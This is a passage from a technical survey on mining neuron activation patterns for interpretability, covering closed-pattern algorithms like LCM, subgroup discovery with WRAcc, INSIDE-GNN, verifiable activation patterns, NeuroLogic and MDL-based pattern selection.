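A naive program would go through all subsets of neurons and check whether each is closed. Close-by-One, an algorithm that Kuznetsov published in 1993, uses closures to jump from one closed pattern to another. Janostik, Konecny and Krajča (2020), in *LCM from FCA Point of View*, show that LCM, one of the fastest miners for this task, is essentially Close-by-One with extra shortcuts. With a minimum support added, the procedure is:

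1. Put the neurons in a fixed order and begin with the closure of the empty pattern.
2. Add a neuron that comes later in the order than the last one added and is not yet in the pattern. Keep only the rows where that neuron is on.
3. If too few rows remain, abandon this branch, because adding more neurons can't bring rows back.
4. Otherwise compute the closure. If it brings in a neuron that comes *before* the one just added, discard the result as a duplicate.
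5. If it doesn't, output the closed pattern and repeat from step 2 with it, then go back and try the remaining neurons.

On the six-row table, with the order A, B, C, D and a minimum support of 3, the algorithm tries ten additions.

| Current pattern | Add | Rows left | Closure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | A | 4 | AB | output |
| AB | C | 3 | ABC | output |
| ABC | D | 1 | | too rare |
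| AB | D | 1 | | too rare |
| empty | B | 5 | B | output |
| B | C | 3 | ABC | duplicate |
| B | D | 2 | | too rare |
| empty | C | 4 | C | output |
| C | D | 2 | | too rare |
| empty | D | 3 | D | output |

The duplicate arises because adding C to B brings in A, and A comes before C. The algorithm had already found ABC by starting from A. In general, the only route to each closed pattern that passes the test is the one that always adds the earliest missing neuron. The program can therefore recognise a duplicate without storing or searching the patterns it has found, which keeps memory use low even when the output is enormous. Uno, Asai and colleagues call this way of extending a pattern "prefix-preserving closure extension" in *An Efficient Algorithm for Enumerating Closed Patterns in Transaction Databases*.

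LCM's shortcuts reduce the work at each step. It finds the rows for all candidate neurons in a single pass over the table. Before going deeper into a branch, it builds a smaller table with only the rows where the current pattern holds, drops columns that are all ones or have too few ones, and merges identical rows, keeping a count. It also stores the results of failed duplicate tests. If adding C to B brings in A, then adding C to any larger pattern that contains B but not A also brings in A, so LCM can skip the attempt. Janostik and colleagues found this last shortcut in Uno's code but not in the published descriptions of LCM.

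These shortcuts suit sparse tables, such as records of supermarket purchases. Neuron tables can be much denser. If each neuron is on for 5% of tokens, a row of 3,072 neurons has about 154 ones on average, and a row of open gates in a gated model has several times as many. *Discovery Data Topology with the Closure Structure* (Makhalova, Buzmakov and colleagues, 2020) reports that storing rows as strings of bits is faster than using lists when tables are small or dense.

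### What "linear time" promises

LCM stands for "Linear time Closed itemset Miner". Its running time is linear in the number of closed patterns, not in the size of the table. *The Complexity of Maximal and Closed Frequent Tree Mining* (Komoto, Kurita and Ono, 2026) explains that researchers measure such algorithms in two other ways because the output can be exponentially larger than the input. An algorithm is output-polynomial if its total time is bounded by a polynomial in the combined size of the input and output. An algorithm's delay is the longest wait between one result and the next.

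The time needed per closed pattern has a guaranteed limit, which similar problems lack. A frequent pattern is *maximal* if no larger frequent pattern contains it. In the six-row table, only ABC and D are maximal. This list is even shorter than the closed one, but it no longer shows that B appears in five rows or AB in four. Unless P = NP, no output-polynomial algorithm can list all maximal frequent patterns.

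The limit can be high, however. Ignatov gives a bound for the version of Close-by-One that adds neurons. It is proportional to the square of the number of neurons, times the number of rows, times the number of patterns. With 3,072 neurons and 500,000 rows, the bound is on the order of 4.7 trillion elementary steps per pattern. Actual runs should need far fewer because the tables shrink as the search goes deeper.

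The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of patterns or put the interesting ones first. The size of the output is hard to predict, because counting all frequent patterns is #P-hard, according to *A Mining-Based Compression Approach for Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2013). This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. An analyst can start with a high minimum support and lower it gradually. The program that accompanies the National Institute of Informatics' *LCM* can count patterns without writing them out, so the analyst can check whether a list is too long before writing it to disk.

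### How quickly the numbers grow

A layer of 3,072 neurons has 4,717,056 pairs, about 4.83 billion triples and 3.7 trillion sets of four. Many of these may never occur, but many others occur by chance. Suppose each neuron is on in 5% of 500,000 rows, independently of the others. Each pair would then be on together in about 1,250 rows, and each triple in about 62. A minimum support of 50 would return more than four billion triples that occur only by chance. Restricting the search to closed patterns would remove almost none of them, because another neuron is extremely unlikely to be on in all of a triple's roughly 62 rows.

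Real neurons aren't independent. The largest measured neuron lattices covered here come from image classifiers. In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika counted the closed patterns for five fruit classifiers with Tanh neurons.

| Neurons | "On" items only | With "off" items |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5,200–6,573 | 126,487–134,100 |
| 32 | 150,884–198,152 | 3,498,829–3,803,799 |

For the classifier based on VGG16, going from 16 to 32 neurons multiplied the number of patterns with off items by almost 28. This is much slower than the worst case, since the number of possible sets of on neurons grows 65,536-fold over the same step. About 8 to 10% of all sets of 16 neurons were closed, compared with less than 0.005% of sets of 32. These figures are a poor basis for estimating the number of patterns in a language model. Tanh neurons are on about half the time, while many language-model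 neurons are on far less often, which should produce fewer patterns per neuron. But one layer of a language model has about a hundred times as many neurons as the 32 used here, and its inputs are far more varied.

*Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales* (Dürrschnabel, Kovda and Stumme, 2021) traces the size of a lattice to contranominal scales in the table. A contranominal scale is a set of n neurons and n rows in which each row has exactly one of the neurons off, a different one each time. Every subset of those neurons is closed, because for each neuron left out, some row has the whole subset on and that neuron off. The scale alone therefore produces 2ⁿ concepts. The six-row table contains a scale with n = 3. Among B, C and D, only D is off in t1, only C in t4 and only B in t5. This scale accounts for at least eight of the nine concepts. A scale of twenty neurons would produce over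 a million. Large scales form most easily among neurons that are usually on, which is another reason to deal with those columns before mining.

The number of patterns in a lattice also exaggerates how much information it contains, because every extent is an intersection of the row sets of single columns. The roughly 130,000 patterns that Hirth and Hanika found for 16 neurons all come from combining 32 columns. They treat the size of the lattice as an upper limit on the number of concepts the network has learned, and a few dozen basic elements as a lower limit, which leaves a very wide range. To make the lattice readable, they looked only at the part around four fruits they suspected the table might not distinguish.

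### Shortening the search

The usual remedy is to raise the minimum support. In the six-row table, a minimum of 4 leaves B, AB and C. This is a serious problem for language models, because many features are rare. Suppose a feature occurs at 50 of 500,000 tokens and always turns on the same five neurons. If each neuron is otherwise on at random in 5% of rows, we would expect all five to be on together by chance in less than one row, so 50 is overwhelming evidence of a real connection. But a minimum of 50 also keeps the four billion meaningless triples, and a minimum of 200 removes both the triples and the feature. Support ranks common coincidences above rare regularities. Huang (2025), in *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules*, criticizes frequency thresholds in other fields for the same reason, and replaces exhaustive search with methods that learn which parts of the search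 space to explore. These methods may find rare patterns sooner, but they can't guarantee finding them all.

The analyst can avoid choosing a minimum support by asking for the k best patterns. But if patterns are scored by support, a pattern can never rank above the smaller patterns inside it, so the top of the list tends to consist of single neurons and pairs that are on most of the time. A different score helps, but only if it reflects what the analyst wants. The Alpine algorithm, which Makhalova and colleagues describe as a successor to LCM, produces closed patterns in order of decreasing support, so whenever the analyst stops it, the list is complete down to some level of support. This is useful when the size of the full output is unknown, but the rare patterns still come last.

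Mining a random sample of rows takes less computation, and any pattern that is closed in the sample and holds in at least one sampled row is also closed in the full table. This is because, for each neuron outside the pattern, the sample contains a row where the pattern holds and that neuron is off, and the full table contains the same row. However, a sample can miss patterns that are closed in the full table. If a sample of the six-row table leaves out t4 and t5, only AB, ABC and ABCD are closed, so B, C and D are lost. A pattern that holds in 1% of rows would appear in about 100 rows of a 10,000-row sample, give or take 10, and the analyst can then count its exact support in one pass over the full table. The feature with 50 tokens would appear in only one sampled row on average, and in none more than a third of the time. Another option is to draw patterns at random, favoring those with better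 scores, which quickly produces a short list but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

Restricting the columns reduces the search the most. A hundred neurons have 161,700 triples, against 4.83 billion for the whole layer. Removing D from the six-row table reduces the number of concepts from nine to five. Dürrschnabel and colleagues choose columns to reduce the number of contranominal scales, and report that the remaining implications are meaningful. For a language model, it might be better to choose neurons for their effect on a behaviour, since Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. The analyst can then compute the closure of each pattern in the full table, which adds any other neurons that are on in all of the pattern's rows. But the search will miss any pattern whose rows can't be separated from the others without an excluded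 neuron.

None of these shortcuts makes the list easy to use. Makhalova and colleagues note that fast algorithms only partly solve the explosion in the number of patterns, because the main difficulties come in processing the results.

### One flipped bit

Whether a pattern is closed depends on exact matches across rows, so a small change in one activation near the threshold can change the list of patterns. With a threshold of 0.1, an activation of 0.101 becomes a 1 and one of 0.099 becomes a 0. Suppose B falls just below its threshold in row t1 of the small table, changing one of the 24 bits. ABC, the largest pattern, now holds in only two rows, so it drops off the list at a minimum support of 3. The rule that B is on whenever A is on no longer holds, and A and AC become closed patterns, with supports of 4 and 3.

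The effect is much worse in larger patterns. If a feature turns on ten neurons at 1,000 tokens, but each neuron independently misses 5% of those tokens, all ten are on together at only about 600. Without the misses, the ten neurons would form one closed pattern. With them, all 1,023 non-empty subsets become closed, because each neuron left out of a subset is off at some of the tokens where the subset is on. These are the redundant patterns that closure was supposed to remove. Makhalova and colleagues warn that the number of closed patterns can grow exponentially with the noise rate, and that listing them all may be infeasible for data of this kind. A miner could tolerate a few missing activations, or keep only the patterns that help to compress the data, but both approaches abandon the simple definition of a closed pattern.

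### An exact analysis of a very small network

Exact concept analysis works best when the table describes the network's own weights and the network is tiny. In *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks*, Schmitt analyses a network with five ReLU neurons that predicts whether a person will donate blood. The data cover 356 people, half of them donors, and include four attributes for each person: months since the last donation, number of donations, total volume given, and months since the first donation. The network predicts correctly for 74% of people.

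Each attribute is scaled between 0 and 1. The network's 16 inputs are products of all four attributes, with each attribute either used directly or subtracted from one. Each combination of on and off neurons defines a cell within which the network is linear, so its output there is a weighted sum of the 16 products. Five neurons allow up to 32 cells, and five of those cells contain 305 of the 356 people. Schmitt writes each weight in those five cells as a 7-bit number, which gives a three-dimensional table of ones and zeros with cells, products and bit positions as its axes. Rounding the weights this way leaves the accuracy at 74%.

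An ordinary formal concept is a rectangle of ones that cannot be extended, once the rows and columns are rearranged. A triadic concept is the equivalent box in three dimensions. Schmitt doesn't list every box, even for this table of 560 bits. The method builds candidate boxes from single elements, which is enough to cover every 1, then repeatedly takes the highest-scoring box and erases its ones until the table has none left. Each box becomes a logical formula. One of the simplest describes people who started donating not long ago, donated recently, and have donated often and in large volume. Everyone who matched it was a donor, but they made up only 9% of the donors in the cells it applied to.

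The size limit is severe because n attributes require 2ⁿ inputs, so thirty attributes would need over a billion. The network also has to be trained on these products, so the method can't be applied to an existing language model. But the scores Schmitt tried for choosing boxes are relevant to mining at any scale. The top three boxes by weighted size correctly classified 52 to 55% of the people in their cells, while the top five by accuracy correctly classified 70 to 72%.

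## Finding neuron patterns that single out a concept or class

An analyst can list closed patterns without knowing what to look for, which is partly why the list is so long. If the analyst knows which tokens a concept applies to, the search can ignore patterns unrelated to that concept. This targeted search is the subgroup discovery introduced earlier. The analyst must specify a target, which is a yes-or-no label for each row, and a description language, which is the set of conditions the search may combine, such as "neuron 5 is on". The search also needs a quality measure to score each combination and a method for choosing which combinations to try.

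Neurons can be either what the analyst searches over or the target of the search. To find out how a layer represents a known concept such as quotation, the analyst labels each token as inside or outside a quotation and searches for combinations of neurons that pick out the tokens inside. To describe what a neuron responds to in terms a person can read, the analyst makes "this neuron is on" the target and searches over properties of the text, such as "the token is capitalised" or "the previous token is a comma". A pattern of several neurons can also be the target.

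### Weighted relative accuracy

A widely used quality measure is weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc), which multiplies the share of rows a pattern covers by the rise in the target's rate over its overall rate. For a pattern that holds in n of N rows, t of them with the target, this is

WRAcc = (n / N) · (t / n − p)

where p is the target's rate in the whole table. Take the six-row table from the discussion of closed patterns, in which the neurons on are ABC in t1 and t2, AB in t3, BD in t4, CD in t5 and ABCD in t6. Suppose the target is true for t1 to t3, so that p is 0.5.

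| Pattern | Rows | Target's rate | WRAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | t1, t2, t3, t6 | 3 of 4 | 4/6 × 0.25 = 0.167 |
| A, B and C | t1, t2, t6 | 2 of 3 | 3/6 × 0.167 = 0.083 |
| A and B, not D | t1, t2, t3 | 3 of 3 | 3/6 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

Adding C to "A and B" halves the score, because it drops a row that has the target and keeps t6, which doesn't. Adding "not D" instead removes only t6 and gives a score of 0.25, the highest possible for this target because WRAcc can't exceed p(1 − p). But "not D" alone also scores 0.25, because D is off only in the three rows with the target. The closed pattern includes everything those rows have in common, but someone who wants a rule for the concept would prefer the shorter version.

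WRAcc also equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the share of target rows that the pattern covers and the share of other rows that it covers. For "A and B" this is 0.25 × (1 − 1/3), again 0.167. Since p is the same for every pattern, WRAcc ranks patterns only by the difference between these two shares.

This ranking works poorly for rare concepts. Suppose a concept applies to 50 of 500,000 tokens. One pattern holds at all 50 and at 9,950 others, so the difference is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A second holds at 40 of the 50 and nowhere else, so the difference is 0.8. WRAcc ranks the first pattern higher, even though the concept doesn't apply to 99.5% of the tokens where that pattern holds. Sampling fewer of the other tokens to balance the table doesn't change this, because neither rate depends on how common the concept is. For rare features, the analyst should require the concept to apply to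 a minimum share of the tokens where a pattern holds, or use a measure that penalises false positives more heavily.

### Searching without trying everything

Scoring all 3.7 trillion sets of four neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer is impractical. *Branch-and-bound* avoids scoring most of them by calculating an optimistic estimate for each pattern, which is an upper limit on the score of any longer version of it. Adding conditions can only remove rows. The best case is to remove every row without the target and keep all t rows with it, which gives a WRAcc of (t / N)(1 − p). In the six-row table, C is on in two rows with the target, so no pattern that includes C can score above 2/6 × 0.5 = 0.167. Once the search has found "not D", which scores 0.25, it can skip all of those patterns.

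Branch-and-bound is guaranteed to find the best pattern in the description language if it runs to the end. Its running time depends on how much of the search space it can skip. A neuron that is on for half of the target rows has an optimistic estimate of half the maximum, even if it is on just as often in all other rows. In a layer with many such neurons, the search can discard little until it finds a very good pattern.

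*Beam search* scores all single conditions, keeps the best w, extends each by one condition, keeps the best w of the results, and so on. With w = 100, it would score at most about 924,000 patterns of up to four neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer. Beam search can miss the best pattern if no part of that pattern scores well. Suppose neurons A and B are each on in half the rows, independently, and the concept is present when both are on or both are off. A and B each score zero alone, so beam search will probably drop them, although the pattern "A and B" scores 0.125.

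*Monte Carlo tree search* also builds patterns one step at a time, but it uses the results so far to choose where to search next. It picks a branch that has scored well on average or has seldom been tried, completes the pattern with random additions, scores it, and updates the averages along the path. This makes it less likely than beam search to abandon a branch permanently after one poor score. It still isn't guaranteed to find the best pattern if it stops before exploring the whole tree.

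Even a guarantee applies only to the best score on this table. Among millions of candidate patterns, some will score well by luck, so the analyst has to correct for the number of patterns tried or check the top scorers on new text.

### Fruit and neurons in both directions

In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika searched in both directions using their classifiers of fruit photographs. For each kind of fruit, they compiled readable features, such as colours and shapes, and its scientific classification from Wikipedia. They then used subgroup discovery software to link these to the on and off states of neurons in the last hidden layer.

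Under one of the resulting rules, neuron 13 is off if a fruit is not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped. The rule for orange fruit mentioned earlier, which has a confidence of about 0.54, is used to predict colour from neurons instead: a fruit is orange if neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all off. Neuron 13 is therefore off for many fruits that are orange and many that are not, and only the combination of the three suggests orange. Labelling neuron 13 from either rule alone would be misleading.

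Confidence is the target's rate among the rows the rule covers, so it is only part of WRAcc. A confidence of 0.54 would be more than five times the base rate if a tenth of the fruits were orange, but barely above it if half were. Hirth and Hanika also found rules that describe taxonomic groups in terms of readable features. The best of these rules covered only members of the group but missed some of them. All of this requires someone to write down the features first, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

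### INSIDE-GNN: a short list of rules for each layer

The most complete system of this kind is INSIDE-GNN, described by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) in *On GNN explanability with activation rules*. It analyses graph neural networks, which classify graphs such as molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer computes a vector of neuron activations for every node from the previous layer's vectors for that node and its neighbours. After two layers, a node's vector therefore reflects everything within two edges of it. The networks in the study have three such layers with 20 ReLU neurons each and sort graphs into two classes.

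The activation table has a row for every node of every graph and counts a neuron as on if its activation is above zero. An *activation rule* pairs a set of neurons from one layer with one of the two classes. A graph supports the rule if at least one of its nodes has all of those neurons on and the network assigns the graph to that class. Because the target is the network's own decision, no one has to label the data.

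INSIDE-GNN scores a rule by how much it adds to what the analyst already knows. Otherwise, most of the ten highest-scoring rules would probably be slight variations on one another. A *background model* represents the analyst's knowledge as the probability that each neuron is on at each node. At the start, it reflects only how often each neuron is on overall and how many neurons are on at each node. The system uses the maximum-entropy probability table that matches those totals because it assumes nothing further.

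A rule's *information content* at a node is the sum of −log₂ P over its neurons, so neurons that are likely to be on under the background model contribute little. The system adds up the information content of the most informative matching node in each supporting graph. It divides this total by the rule's *description length*, defined as 1 + 0.6 × the number of neurons, which slightly favours short rules. It then subtracts the same ratio calculated for graphs in the other class, with weights that correct for one class being more common.

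In a small example from the paper, a rule with two neurons holds in two graphs of one class and none of the other. The background model gives the neurons probabilities of 0.73 and 0.35 in one graph, and 0.999 and 0.47 in the other. The information content is about 3.1 bits, almost none of which comes from the neuron with probability 0.999. Dividing by the description length of 2.2 gives a score of about 1.4.

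After choosing the best rule, the system sets those probabilities to 1 wherever the rule's neurons are on together. The rule then contributes zero bits, as does any part of another rule that repeats it. The search repeats with the updated model, stopping after ten rules for each layer and class or when the best score falls below 10. Because each round uses branch-and-bound and considers only closed patterns, it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring rule at that point, but choosing rules one at a time doesn't guarantee the best set of ten.

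Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested the system on one artificial dataset and five datasets of real molecules and proteins. Each graph in the artificial dataset, BA2, contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. They measured how much of the network's behaviour the rules capture by counting how many nodes in each graph matched each rule, then training a decision tree to predict the network's decision from those counts.

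| Dataset | Time to find rules | Rules | Tree's agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 (artificial) | 3 minutes | 20 | 98% |
| Aids (activity against HIV) | 1.4 hours | 60 | 96% |
| BBBP (permeability) | 1.7 hours | 60 | 89% |
| Mutagen (mutagenicity) | 11.7 hours | 60 | 87% |
| DD (proteins) | 59 hours | 47 | 86% |
| Proteins | 2.3 hours | 29 | 87% |

These are good results for at most 60 rules. In the Aids dataset, though, four fifths of the molecules belong to one class, so always guessing that class would agree with the network about 80% of the time.

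The running times are discouraging for language models. The DD table has about 313,000 rows, comparable to a table of 500,000 tokens, but only 20 columns per layer, one for each neuron. Although 20 neurons have only about a million subsets, the search took two and a half days. The researchers conclude that their exhaustive search is feasible but not yet practical, and suggest beam search or Monte Carlo tree search instead.

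### From a rule to a readable subgraph

A chemist can't learn anything from a rule such as "neurons 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 are on". The second step in INSIDE-GNN therefore takes the rule as its target and searches for properties of a node's surroundings that distinguish nodes matching the rule from other nodes. It scores these descriptions by weighted relative accuracy (WRAcc).

One version uses numbers, such as how many neighbours a node has and how many triangles it belongs to. For the rule just quoted, from the network trained on BA2, the best description is a node with two unconnected neighbours, one of which belongs to a triangle. This description picks out the bottom corners of the house, with a WRAcc of 0.24 out of a possible 0.25. Another BA2 rule scored well for the house class even though it matched nodes with two neighbours and no triangles nearby, which are not specific to houses.

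The other version searches for the piece of a molecule that best separates matching nodes from the rest. On Mutagen it found parts of several structures that chemists already associate with toxicity, including a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens, as in aromatic amines, and one with two oxygens, as in aromatic nitro groups. Some rules had the same best subgraph. The results don't show whether the network learned the same feature more than once or the rules differ in ways that a single subgraph cannot express.

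A subgraph can be common among matching nodes without being what activates the neurons. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, addresses this with DISCERN, which builds a new graph and runs it through the network. DISCERN starts from the same activation rules and uses Monte Carlo tree search to add one edge at a time, looking for a graph whose activations are as close as possible to the rule's pattern of ones and zeros. It measures closeness by cosine similarity or cross-entropy and adds a bonus for realistic bonds between atoms.

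When DISCERN used the cosine score, the activations of its graphs were an average distance of 3.1 to 3.4 from the rule on Aids, BBBP and Mutagen. The average was 3.7 to 4.2 for the subgraphs with the best WRAcc, and 4.1 to 4.6 for both an adapted version of the earlier graph generator XGNN and random graphs. This comparison favours DISCERN over the WRAcc method, which doesn't try to minimise this distance. DISCERN's graphs are not always possible molecules; for example, one contained a hydrogen atom with two bonds.

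The researchers also used the rules and graphs to explain individual decisions, and compared them with three established explanation methods. *Fidelity* is how much the network's confidence in its decision falls after removing the part of the graph that the explanation identifies, so higher is better. *Infidelity* is how much it falls after keeping only that part, so lower is better.

| Fidelity / infidelity | Aids | BBBP | Mutagen |
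|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes matching a rule | 0.175 / 0.767 | 0.362 / 0.374 | 0.582 / 0.237 |
| DISCERN (cosine) | 0.025 / 0.079 | 0.175 / 0.149 | 0.311 / 0.214 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.036 / 0.036 | 0.100 / 0.099 | 0.177 / 0.140 |
| PGExplainer | 0.032 / 0.038 | 0.098 / 0.098 | 0.157 / 0.157 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.089 / 0.765 | 0.212 / 0.392 | 0.260 / 0.354 |

The rules score clearly higher on fidelity, but the system chose the rule with the highest fidelity for each graph, so it had several attempts at the measure it was scored on. On BA2, the matching nodes and their edges also made up 99.8% of the graph, and removing nearly everything is bound to change the decision. A fairer comparison limits each explanation to five edges. With that limit, the rules still scored higher on Mutagen, at 0.450 compared with 0.226 for the best of the other methods.

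Converting the rules into readable graphs lowers fidelity from 0.582 to 0.311 on Mutagen, and on Aids fidelity falls below that of all three established methods. Infidelity improves on all three datasets, most of all on Aids.

### Patterns that a solver can verify

Every score so far depends on which rows are in the table. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) wanted patterns that guarantee a class for every possible input, including ones nobody has collected. Building their *neural activation patterns* takes a single pass over the data and no search. For each class, a neuron enters the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the class's training images, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. The pattern leaves out all other neurons.

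They applied this to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with four layers of 256 neurons. The test set has 1,135 images of the digit 1.

| δ | Images of 1 that fit the pattern | Other digits that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

Lowering δ allows more neurons into the pattern, and an image has to match all of them. At δ = 0.99, each neuron can deviate from the pattern on up to 1% of the training images. Those images differ from neuron to neuron, so only 84% of the test images match the whole pattern.

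The researchers then gave the patterns to Marabou, a solver that either proves a statement about a network or finds a counterexample. On/off conditions suit such a solver because a ReLU neuron is linear once its state is fixed. For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input that fits the pattern as a 1. It also proved that no input can fit the patterns of two different digits. For δ = 1.00, it found inputs close to a real image of a 1 that fit the pattern but that the network classifies as another digit. The δ = 1.00 pattern would still score higher on WRAcc, because it covers far more of the 1s and hardly any other digits. WRAcc doesn't reflect the counterexamples because it is calculated only from the images in the dataset.

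Provable patterns can still be very long. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried removing each neuron in turn and left it out if the solver could still prove the result. For the digit 1, this shortened the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised the share of test images that fit from 70% (the earlier paper reported 84%) to 99%. This took 745 calls to the solver, while removing random groups of neurons took 27 calls and left 559 neurons. A condition on 491 neurons is useful as a certificate but too long to serve as an explanation for a human reader. For VGG-19, an image model with 8,192 neurons in the layers they examined, the researchers could estimate which neurons were important but could not verify the pattern.

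Neither study used text, and the size of network that a solver can handle is a serious obstacle to applying this to language models.

### NeuroLogic: choosing thresholds for each class

One system in this family, *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025), does run on text. It extracts rules from DistilBERT, a six-layer language model with about 66 million parameters. The model was fine-tuned to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Each row of the data is a whole tweet rather than a token.

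For each neuron and each class, NeuroLogic tries every threshold and keeps the one with the highest *purity*, which is the share of the class's tweets at or above the threshold plus the share of other tweets below it. Purity equals one plus the difference of rates that determines WRAcc, so choosing a threshold by purity is subgroup discovery with a single condition, in which the threshold is part of the search. A neuron that distinguishes sad tweets only at very high activations can get a high threshold for sadness and a different one for joy. The resulting table suits the concept better than one with general-purpose thresholds, but the analyst has to make a new table for every concept.

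The researchers kept the 15 purest neurons per class, so each tweet becomes a row of 15 ones and zeros. Joining all the distinct rows from a class with "or" gives a long, exact rule for that class, which a decision tree then shortens. In the last layer, the shorter rules have 20 to 38 alternatives per emotion, each with four to six conditions, and most conditions require a neuron to be on.

Rules from the last layer classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, against 80.59% for DistilBERT itself. Rules from layer 1 classified 39% correctly, and rules from layer 4 classified 67%. The average purity of the selected neurons rose from 1.1 to 1.8 over the six layers. The near-perfect match in the last layer is less impressive because the model has nearly completed its classification by then, and there are only four classes. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can also be wrong about different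 tweets, so the match doesn't prove that the rules reproduce the model's individual predictions.

The researchers connected the rules with words by masking particular words in particular positions, such as "sad" at the end of a tweet, and checking whether a rule stopped holding. In the first two layers, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common function words. In the last layer, it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and similar words. A word list derived this way detected sad tweets better than EmoLex, a fixed dictionary of emotion words, with an F1 score of 0.499 against 0.297. Masking gives stronger evidence of what makes a rule hold than looking at the rule's examples does, but it can only find words and positions that the researchers included.

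*Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to image classifiers. It gives each GELU neuron separate conditions for high and low activations, because either can be evidence for a class.

### Who chooses the target

All of these methods need a target in advance. An analyst who searches for quotations will find out how well a few neurons pick out quotations, but will not learn about a feature that nobody thought to label. This is a serious limitation for language models, because the main advantage that Peng and colleagues still see in SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody had named. For a named concept, a simple linear classifier trained on the full activations will often be more accurate than subgroup discovery, but a neuron pattern has the advantage that one can read the whole rule.

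A partial answer is to use targets that don't need human labels. INSIDE-GNN uses the network's own decisions. The equivalent for a language model is the token it predicts next. The analyst could search for the neurons that are on when the model's top prediction is "is" and not "are". Each of GPT-2's 50,257 possible next tokens would need a separate search, although many are too rare to bother with. The method would work best in late layers, where the activations are closest to the output. It would probably miss features that affect many predictions slightly, or that matter only several tokens later.

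The targets can also come from clustering, where the analyst groups similar tokens automatically and then looks for a neuron pattern that singles out each group. If the clustering uses the same activations as the search, the pattern may only describe how the algorithm divided up those activations. Clustering the texts with a different model avoids this circularity, but the targets are then that model's concepts. SAE latents could also serve as targets. A short neuron pattern that closely matched a latent would be easier to state than the latent itself, but the search would be limited to what the SAE had already found.

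The analyst can also start with patterns mined without labels and search for text properties that describe them, much as INSIDE-GNN does in its second step. The analyst then doesn't have to guess the whole concept, but still needs a list of properties from which to build the description. If no combination of those properties expresses a feature, the feature will still appear, but without a usable label.

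## Cutting the list down to a few distinct patterns

Many patterns on the list will cover nearly the same tokens, whether the analyst lists closed patterns or ranks patterns by how well they single out a concept. Closure merges patterns only if they occur in exactly the same rows, so two patterns that differ by a single row both stay on the list. If neurons A and B are on together in 1,000 rows and C is also on in 990 of them, AB and ABC are both closed. An analyst who has read the tokens for AB will learn almost nothing from those for ABC.

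### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is *Jaccard overlap*, the number of rows where both patterns hold divided by the number where at least one does. For AB and ABC, it is 0.99. For two unrelated neurons that are each on in 5% of rows, it is about 0.026. An analyst can go down the list from the best-scoring pattern, keeping each pattern only if its overlap with every pattern already kept is below a limit such as 0.5.

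Two patterns can have a low Jaccard overlap even when every row of one is also a row of the other. If the smaller pattern has 100 rows and the larger has 1,000, the overlap is 0.1. Dividing the number of shared rows by the smaller pattern's row count gives 1. But it isn't obvious that the smaller pattern should be removed, because "names of bridges" is a different feature from "names of places" even if it covers no new tokens.

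Another option is to count the rows that each pattern newly covers. The six-row table from the discussion of closed patterns has five closed patterns with a support of at least 3: B, AB, ABC, C and D. B covers five rows, C adds the sixth, and the other three add nothing. Keeping only B and C makes a very short list, but it no longer shows that B is on whenever A is. If we count ones instead of rows, every pattern adds something and seems worth keeping. B covers 5 of the table's 16 ones, AB adds 4, ABC and D add 3 each, and C adds the last. Neither count includes the effort of reading a pattern, so the analyst still has to decide where to stop.

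### Choosing patterns by compression

The minimum description length (MDL) principle measures both the benefit and the cost of a pattern in bits. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, gives the total to minimise as

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the length of the list of patterns and L(D | M) is the length of the table when written with their help. A redundant pattern lengthens the list without shortening the table. Nobody has to produce the compressed file, since only the lengths matter.

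Suppose neurons X and Y are each on in 20 of 100 rows, 18 of them shared. Writing down Y's column by itself means specifying which 20 of the 100 rows contain a one, which takes

log₂ C(100, 20) ≈ 68.9 bits

Now add the rule X → Y, meaning that Y is usually on when X is. If X's column is already known, it is enough to specify the 18 of X's 20 rows where the rule holds and the 2 other rows where Y is on:

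log₂ C(20, 18) + log₂ C(100, 2) ≈ 7.6 + 12.3 ≈ 19.8 bits

The rule saves 49 bits, minus its own length. In the ExplaiNN algorithm's encoding, that length is about 8 bits if X and Y are the only neurons, and about 31 bits if they come from two layers of 3,072 equally active neurons, because specifying them then takes more bits. Both lengths are below 49 bits, so the rule is worth keeping in either case. If X and Y shared only 4 rows, as expected by chance, Y's column would take 72.5 bits with the rule, more than without it.

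MDL can also keep rare features that a minimum support would remove. In the earlier example, a feature turns on five neurons at 50 of 500,000 tokens, and each neuron is otherwise on in 5% of rows. A rule that predicts the fifth neuron from the other four saves about 200 bits and takes about 70 bits to write down. Predicting one neuron from two unrelated ones makes the table longer, so MDL rejects the billions of triples that occur by chance.

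However, the result depends on the encoding. Galbrun encodes the same six-column, nine-row table in two ways. Replacing frequent patterns with short codewords reduces its length from 92.5 to 63.3 bits, while dividing it into dense and sparse blocks reduces it only from 118.2 to 113.4 bits. Galbrun acknowledges that designing the encoding can look like "putting your fingers on the scale". MDL also provides a way to score sets of patterns, but not a way to find the best one. Checking every possible set is generally infeasible, so algorithms look for a good set instead.

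### ExplaiNN: rules between layers

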